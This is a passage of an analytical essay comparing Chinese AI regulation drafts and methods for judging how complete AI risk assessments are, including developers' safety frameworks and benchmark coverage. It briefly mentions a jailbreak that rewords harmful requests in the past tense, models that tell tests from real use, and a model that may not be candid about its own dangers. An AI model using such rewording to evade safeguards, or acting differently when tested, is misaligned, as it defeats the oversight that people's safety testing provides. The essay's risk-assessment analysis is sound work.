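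The list is also not quite closed, because several groups end with an entry for "other" violations, much like Kaplan and Garrick's extra line for scenarios nobody has thought of. But the provider only has to write some questions under that heading. Unlike signatories of the EU Code, it does not have to search for unlisted harms.

Most of the 31 risks concern what the model writes or draws. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026), an article in a newspaper for prosecutors, reports that in August 2025 Shanghai prosecutors found that a company's model would produce pictures of soldiers with cigarettes and tattoos. A content test is well suited to catching this, but less suited to catching discrimination in hiring. A model can refuse to write an insult about people from Henan and still rank their CVs lower, and the provider will notice only if some of its test questions compare applicants who are identical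 except for where they come from.

A provider could include a request for a nerve agent in the terrorism or national security category, but the test would show only whether the model refused, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusal. The EU Code addresses this by having testers use the model version with the fewest safeguards.

### Framework 2.0

The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers a much wider range of risks, which it sorts into three classes. The first includes risks from the technology itself, such as flaws in the model, its data or the surrounding system. The second includes risks that arise when people use the technology, for example in cyberattacks or false content. The third includes wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, such as lost jobs. The framework also mentions people losing control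 of AI, and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

An annex grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the application, how intelligent the system is and how widely people use it. A model could therefore get a higher grade for summarising patients' records than for answering questions about returned goods, as Novelli and colleagues would want. A general-purpose model's capability and scale of use can also raise its grade, whereas a list of uses alone would not take them into account.

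The annex sets out principles, however, so two assessors could easily put the same hospital tool on different levels. More importantly, the framework is not binding. If a developer gave its own model the highest grade, the framework would not require it to report to the state or delay the release.

### The model law and its negative list

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, published a model AI law in August 2023. The English translation is DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

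The draft relies on a negative list of products and services that nobody may develop or supply without a permit. A new National AI Office would write and update the list. Under Article 23, the office would consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, stole or misused it.

That criterion suits a model that could break into hospital networks, since a thief could do great damage with it. It works poorly for a biased recruitment tool, which can reject the wrong people without being stolen or attacked.

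An applicant for a permit must submit a security assessment report, along with evidence about its staff, risk management and emergency plans. The office has 45 days to decide and can take another 10. Because Article 24 requires the permit before development begins, a developer would sometimes have to assess a model it had not yet trained, and the report could cover little more than the developer's plans. Article 29 partly makes up for this by requiring the company to apply again if a change in the technology, the setting or the users alters the risk.

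If a product is not on the list, its provider must file a self-assessment within 10 working days of offering it. Article 38 also requires every provider to identify and control risks before and during use, taking account of the setting and the audience. Because the article doesn't specify uses or harms, this duty is close to exhaustive, although the measures need only be "reasonable and necessary".

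Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, regardless of how the models are used. They must manage risks to national security, the public interest, people's rights and the economic order, set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, and publish a yearly report. The draft sets no size threshold and does not define a foundation model, so a start-up could have the same duties as the largest developer.

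Later revisions kept the negative list. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) combines it with more help for small companies and some protection from liability for generative AI.

### Critical AI in the rival draft

Article 42 of the draft *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) requires every developer and provider to assess security risks before offering a product. The draft has no permit list. The assessment must cover security, possible discrimination, and effects on the public interest and individual rights. They must also check whether any required ethics review has taken place and whether the safeguards are adequate. If the product changes significantly, they must assess it again.

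Stricter duties apply to "critical AI". Under Article 50, this covers AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The draft gives no figures for that level. Other laws could add further cases.

Developers and providers of critical AI must assess it at least once a year, correct any problems and report to the authorities. They must also have a dedicated security department and an emergency plan. If critical AI harms someone, the provider is liable unless the provider can prove that it was not at fault.

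Officials decide which systems are critical and tell the provider, whereas under the EU's list the provider makes the first decision. When officials decide, a company has less room to avoid the category by describing its product differently, but the authorities have to review a great many products.

Articles 69 to 76 of the draft also set rules for particular applications. Courts, doctors and government bodies may use AI only for advice. Other rules cover news, social media bots, biometric identification, self-driving cars and social credit. No article deals specifically with hiring. Article 37 forbids employers to dismiss or punish workers on the basis of AI alone, but it does not protect job applicants. A rejected applicant might be able to demand an explanation and a human decision under Article 35.

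Article 77 covers general-purpose AI of any size. Its developers must regularly assess safety in light of "risks and system capabilities" and report the results. No other provision in either draft is closer to the dangerous-capability tests that Shevlane and colleagues proposed, but the article doesn't specify any capability or harm. Its scope is also uncertain, because the Chinese term for general-purpose AI can also mean artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities. The draft defines the term as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in multiple fields, a definition that today's chat models seem to meet.

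| | Model law, version 1.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a basic assessment | Offering any AI product or service | Offering any AI product or service |
| What triggers stricter duties | A place on the negative list | Use, effect on people, or the scale of a foundation model |
| Is a general-purpose model covered regardless of use? | Yes, at any size, if it is a foundation model | Yes, at any size, with stricter duties for large ones |
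| What the assessment must cover | Risks in general; for foundation models, risks to four broad interests | Discrimination, public and individual interests, security, ethics review and safeguards |
| Does the state approve it beforehand? | Yes, for the negative list | Not as a rule, though other laws may require a licence |

Article 95 of the second draft leaves a very large gap by excluding free and open-source AI from the whole law. A developer that offered its most powerful model as a free download would not have to assess it, while a competitor that sold access to a weaker model would have to report every year. The exclusion may encourage open research, but releasing a dangerous model for free does not make it safer, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

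Neither draft is an official bill. The model law came out of a government-funded project, and such drafts are often a first step towards legislation, according to the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *The making of an Artificial Intelligence Law*, but legislators vary in how much they use them. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reported that Zhejiang University published another draft in October 2026, which tries to address companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Those companies would presumably object to needing a permit for every product on a negative list.

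### Should China keep regulating one application at a time?

Zhang defends the existing approach because it is quick and deals with risks people can already observe. Zhang says officials do not have to guess which hypothetical harms will matter, and can revise each set of rules in light of the last. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that industries differ too much for one law and that separate rules are more precise, "avoiding the excessive generality that often accompanies comprehensive legislation", as China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) translates it. He favours passing a general law later, once legislators better understand the technology and its uses.

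China has regulated quickly, producing five sets of rules in about four years, while the EU's core duties for sensitive uses will not apply before December 2027. But part of that speed comes from leaving out the legislature. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which rank below statutes. A lawyer quoted by 钟 explains that courts can use them as evidence of how careful a provider should have been, but cannot rely on them directly to decide whether training on a book infringed its copyright. Zhi himself wants to move the rules on filing and security assessment into higher-ranking law within three to five years.

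Fragmentation is the more common complaint. 钟 warns that when each department regulates only its own field, risks that cross several fields go unregulated. Rules can also overlap. An assistant that recommends products, imitates voices and chats like a friend could come under all five sets of rules at once. The model law's National AI Office was meant to prevent this. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, Mingli Shi describes the problem with a Chinese saying about nine dragons governing the water.

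The argument for writing rules after problems are observed is also harder to apply to general-purpose models. Zhang acknowledges that the risks of generative AI can arise unpredictably in many contexts, which makes it hard to know which application needs the next set of rules. For many harms, waiting is still defensible. Regulators wrote rules for AI companions after seeing people become dependent on them, which was too late for some users but in time for others. Waiting is harder to defend when the first observed problem could be an engineered epidemic, because later rules could not undo the harm.

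Some binding rules also apply to development. The amended Cybersecurity Law has provisions on AI, and in April 2026 China issued trial rules on ethics review. The draft of those rules required organisations that create models to have a committee confirm that the technology does not endanger human life or undermine the Party-led social order, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. A committee could ask about biological weapons under such a mandate, but this is much weaker than a required test with a pass mark, which China already has for regional prejudice.

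A comprehensive AI law would not necessarily close the gap. In 2025 several members of the legislature proposed one that would divide applications into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk, much as the EU does, though China is unlikely to adopt such a framework, according to Geopolitechs. Classifying applications would not by itself require anyone to test whether a model can help with weapons. The law would also need to impose a separate duty on developers of large models, such as the one in Article 77, and specify the harms that duty covers.

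## How complete an assessment can be

A Chinese official can check that a provider has tested its chat assistant for all 31 risks in China's technical document, but nobody can verify that this list, or any other drawn up by legislators or developers, covers every risk. If developers had a duty to assess all foreseeable risks, a regulator would have to decide whether a developer had missed any, without a list known to be complete.

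### The scenario nobody thought of

Naming one missing risk is enough to show that a list is incomplete, but a team could show that its list is complete only if it already knew every way the model could cause harm, in which case it wouldn't need to search. A team that has described 300 risk scenarios and can't think of another may still have missed some.

Nuclear engineers argued in the 1970s about how complete a risk assessment could be. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US government published in 1975, estimated the risk from nuclear power plants by tracing chains of failures from a first fault to a release of radiation. Between the draft and the final version, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled much of a reactor's safety equipment. The draft had hardly covered fires. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist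 Harold Lewis concluded that no such study could be complete in a mathematical sense, and that analysts should instead try to show that whatever they had left out added little to the total risk. The next year, operators at Three Mile Island misread the state of their reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, a kind of mistake that the study had largely left out.

Some critics went further than Lewis and argued that if the real danger lies in what the analysts haven't thought of, careful work on everything else is no reason to trust the result. Kaplan and Garrick answered this objection with their extra line for "other" scenarios. The question then becomes how often unlisted accidents happen, and experience provides some evidence on that.

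By a statistical rule of thumb, if no accident missing from the risk assessment has happened in n years of operation, the yearly rate of such accidents is probably below 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). A thousand years of operation, added up over many nuclear reactors, would put the rate below 0.3 percent a year for each reactor. But the rule assumes that the future resembles the past, and AI developers often replace their models within months. By the same rule, a model that has been on the market for six months without such an accident could still cause up to six a year.

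A developer also can't tell from a line for "other" which safeguard to build. At most, it can keep general ones ready, such as releasing the model to a few customers first and being able to withdraw it quickly.

### Ways to search more widely

The aid that requires the fewest resources is a taxonomy, a classified list of risks that other people have already described. The largest is probably the one in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database started at MIT that now holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. It sorts them by cause (a human or an AI, deliberate or not, before or after release) and by seven areas of harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database has grown roughly as follows.

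| Version | Lists added | Risks added | Risks per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 22 |

New lists haven't added fewer and fewer entries, as they should have if the collection were nearly complete and each entry were a different risk. But many entries overlap because people describe the same risk in different words, so we can't tell from the table how many risks are still missing. The number of subdomains, the finer categories into which the database sorts its entries, has only risen from 23 in the first version to 24 now. People who study AI risk seem to agree fairly well on the broad kinds of harm, though their agreement is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, since they read one another's lists.

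A developer should not rely on just one of these lists. When the database first appeared, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported that even the most thorough list missed about 30 percent of the risks in the whole collection. Comparing several lists takes little effort. Researchers can also use taxonomies to look for gaps in law. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) matches more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents to categories of risk.

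A taxonomy can remind an assessor to consider cyberattacks, but it doesn't describe how someone might use the model being assessed against a hospital. To develop such specific scenarios, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, draw on methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and propose sampling the possibilities systematically.

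In their method, the assessor considers four aspects of a system: what it can do, what it knows, what its tools and surroundings allow, and where harm could occur. The assessor divides each aspect into narrower ones, down to single hazards, then takes one narrow aspect at a time, holds the others fixed and asks what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level. For example, if a hospital's record-summarising tool also gained access to the prescription system, a missed allergy might lead to a wrong prescription before any doctor had read the summary.

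The assessor also looks separately for harm from incompetence, such as missing the allergy, and harm from competence. For example, an agent told to shorten the waiting list might cause the second kind by cancelling the appointments of patients who take the longest to treat. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal this harm, because the agent has done what it was told.

For each hazard, the assessor traces the steps from the system to the harm and also works backwards from the harm. The assessor estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and records the assumptions behind them. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for finding omissions, but a hospital deciding whether to pay for another pharmacist will need a better estimate.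 A fair trial of the method would have several teams assess the same model, some using the method and others starting from a blank page, and compare what they found.

Open-ended testing can reveal problems that few people would have thought to list beforehand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of a review by more than 100 experts, mention that researchers got past models' safeguards by rewording harmful requests in the past tense. But what testers find depends on who they are, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability.

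Other faults appear only after release. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Developers need reports from real use to find such problems.

Experts think highly of incident reporting, but few countries have a working system for it. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Between 70 and 91 percent, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For risk assessments before release, the range was 70 to 86 percent. These are opinions about measures assumed to be compulsory and well run, and only 8 percent of the experts worked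 in industry. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent, so seven at most, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Past assessments could also be checked against incident reports. If 60 incidents were reported in the year after a model's release, and the developer's assessment had described 51 of them, it covered 85 percent of the reported incidents. The rules for what counts as a match would have to be set in advance, because an entry like "misuse by criminals" is broad enough to match almost anything. The method would also miss harms that nobody reports, such as when someone loses a housing benefit because a chatbot gave them a wrong answer.

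Developers can also have a language model write the scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend this as one source of ideas, provided that people select from the results. A program might combine 20 kinds of user, 25 fields of work and 10 harms into 5,000 prompts, have the model write a scenario for each, and merge near-duplicates. If 3,000 are left and an expert spends three minutes on each, reading them takes 150 hours, which is feasible for a large developer. It is harder to know whether the scenarios go beyond the existing literature, since the model was trained on it. A developer that uses its own model to list the model's dangers must also consider whether the answer is candid.

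### Estimating what two teams missed

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later making a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for lists.

Suppose two teams assess the same model without talking to each other. The first finds 40 risks and the second finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The first team therefore found 24 of the second team's 30 risks, or 80 percent. If it also found 80 percent of all risks, its 40 risks point to a total of 50:

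N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of risks each team found, m is the number of risks both found, and N is the estimated total. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different risks, so they probably missed about four. Allowing for chance, the total could be from 46 to about 55.

In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories applied the method to software inspection. Several reviewers read the same design document separately, and the researchers used the overlap between their lists to estimate how many faults remained and to help decide whether to inspect the document again. Later researchers tested the method on documents with a known number of faults and found that the estimates were often too low, especially with few reviewers.

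The same thing would happen with AI risks, because some are much easier to think of than others. Suppose the model really has 80 risks, of which 40 are obvious and 40 obscure. The first team finds 36 obvious risks and 4 obscure ones, and the second finds 27 and 3. If the teams work independently, they will share about

36 × 27 / 40 + 4 × 3 / 40 = 24.6 risks.

The formula then gives a total of about 49 risks, almost the same as before, although there are 80. The teams' lists overlap mostly because both teams have found the obvious risks. If neither team includes a biologist, there may be a group of risks that neither could have found, and comparing their lists will not reveal it.

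The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one team specialises in cyberattacks and the other in discrimination, so they find few of the same risks, or if they describe the same risk differently and nobody notices. Missing 6 of the 24 matches would raise the estimate from 50 to 67.

Two runs of the same language model would be a particularly poor substitute for two teams. If each run produced 200 scenarios and 190 appeared in both, the formula would give an estimate of almost no missed scenarios, even though the overlap shows only that the model repeats itself.

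Capture-recapture is therefore more useful for deciding to continue a search than for deciding to stop. If two teams with different backgrounds find few of the same risks, the developer should keep looking. If they find mostly the same risks, the developer has learned less and still doesn't know whether the four missing risks are trivial or include the worst one.

### What developers promise to look for

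The best evidence on how widely developers search for risks comes from their published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so some of the shortfall would be fairly easy to close.

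The median score for risk identification was 16 percent. Nine of the companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, and most give little or no reason for leaving out the others. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk. For example, it must be plausible, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. But they don't explain which criteria the excluded risks fail. Biased hiring would probably fail two, since it is not new and can often be remedied, and either company could have explained this in a sentence.

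Cohere says it excludes nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because research on how likely such harms are is still immature. This is candid, but it is an odd reason not to assess them, since a poorly studied risk could be small or very large.

Every company scored between 0 and 10 percent on looking for new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, hint that red-teaming might reveal some, but no policy describes a process designed to find them.

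These scores measure companies' written policies, and a company may do more or less than its policy says. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because its policy doesn't commit it to continuing. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results it had promised in its policy. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's policy, which came third. They disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

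Bengio and colleagues list which risks the same 12 companies' policies cover. Counting their entries gives the following totals.

| Risk | Policies that cover it | On the EU Code's required list? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | Yes |
| Loss of control, or AI that automates AI research | 9 | Yes |
| Manipulation | 3 | Yes |
| Discrimination | 2 | No |

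### What developers test and report

Standard public tests show nearly the opposite. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU Code tells developers to consider. A language model sorted the questions, after the researchers had checked its judgment against that of human experts on 597 of them.

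| What the questions test | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Making things up | 105,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,000 |
| Manipulating or deceiving people | 640 |
| Cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues chose general benchmarks that developers often report, plus one newer set of expert questions. They left out specialised tests such as SecureBio, a biology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic have used, and could not include confidential testing by outside evaluators. Their results therefore do not show that developers test thoroughly for bias and hardly at all for weapons. The number of questions is also a poor measure of depth. A simulated attack on a company network may take a model days and reveal more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions would,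 but it would count as one item.

The large numbers also overstate how much the benchmarks cover. Most of the questions about making things up are ordinary exam questions that a model might get wrong, and a single benchmark supplies about 96 percent of the questions on bias. Prandi and colleagues calculate that 88 percent of all the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but only because they treat false statements and bias as parts of it. Questions that test manipulation directly are 0.3 percent of the total. Their more modest conclusion is sound: good scores on public benchmarks can't show by themselves that a developer has assessed the risks in the Code.

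In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked at harms that safety policies mostly omit. They examined 186 reports developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test) on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data.

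Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The difference is partly due to how the team collected its sources. It searched for outside studies by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, but included developers' reports whatever they contained. A paper about bias will describe a bias test in more detail than a general report on a new model. The developers' low score is still informative on its own, and outsiders can't fill the gap on some topics. Only the developer knows how much electricity it used or what it paid the people who labelled its data, and just 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned such work.

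Reporting on several topics has also declined. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest one in the sample. The average score for bias varies more from quarter to quarter, rising from 0.32 in one quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the next, so a single quarter's average is weak evidence of a trend.

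### Does listing a risk change the testing?

Most safety policies cover weapons and cyberattacks, and few cover discrimination. The dates only weakly support the conclusion that companies work on what the law lists and neglect everything else.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety policies in 2023, and the Code appeared in July 2025. The Code's drafters could see which risks companies were already testing for, so the policies may have influenced its list of risks more than the reverse. The policies and the list also drew on the same research about severe risks.

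The neglect of other risks also started early, with environmental reporting falling sharply after the third quarter of 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. Developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave other explanations. One called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies didn't want to look bad, and another said the political climate had led their company to play down bias. The International AI Safety Report also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from its 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most advanced models. No law required this, and its writers expected other bodies, including a United Nations panel, to cover the broader concerns.

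Some signs suggest that law affects what developers assess. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that social impact tests often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The Code required developers to assess manipulation before most companies had put it in their policies. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added new sections to their policies in 2025, some of them on manipulation. Google published its section on manipulation in September, two months after the Code. But OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its policy tracks that April, when a draft of the Code already required developers to assess manipulation. As a signatory, OpenAI now has to assess manipulation anyway.

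A legal duty may also lead a company to write another document without searching more thoroughly for risks. In December 2025, a month before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework. Stelling and colleagues chose to score Anthropic's older, voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive.

An effect of the law can also be missing from public reports, because a developer that reports little may still have tested its models. China's official test has required questions on nine kinds of discrimination since 2024. Yet the Chinese developer Z.ai averages only 0.29 out of 3 for what it reports about bias when it releases a model, and DeepSeek averages 1. Some of these models may be older than the test, or the companies may have sent their results to the regulator without publishing them.

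To separate the effect of a list from other changes, researchers would need to know how much testing each risk received before and after testing for the listed risks became compulsory. Suppose that companies that signed the Code spent 5 days testing each new model for manipulation before July 2025 and 15 days afterwards, while their testing for privacy rose from 5 days to 9. If both would otherwise have grown equally, putting manipulation on the list added about 6 days of testing, though companies might have taken some of those days from privacy testing.

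Meta might serve as a comparison because it didn't sign the Code of Practice, but it is a single company and has the same duty under the AI Act as the signatories. With so few developers, one company's change of policy could dominate the result. The AI Office is in the best position to attempt the comparison, since it could ask signatories to report how much time they spent testing for each risk.
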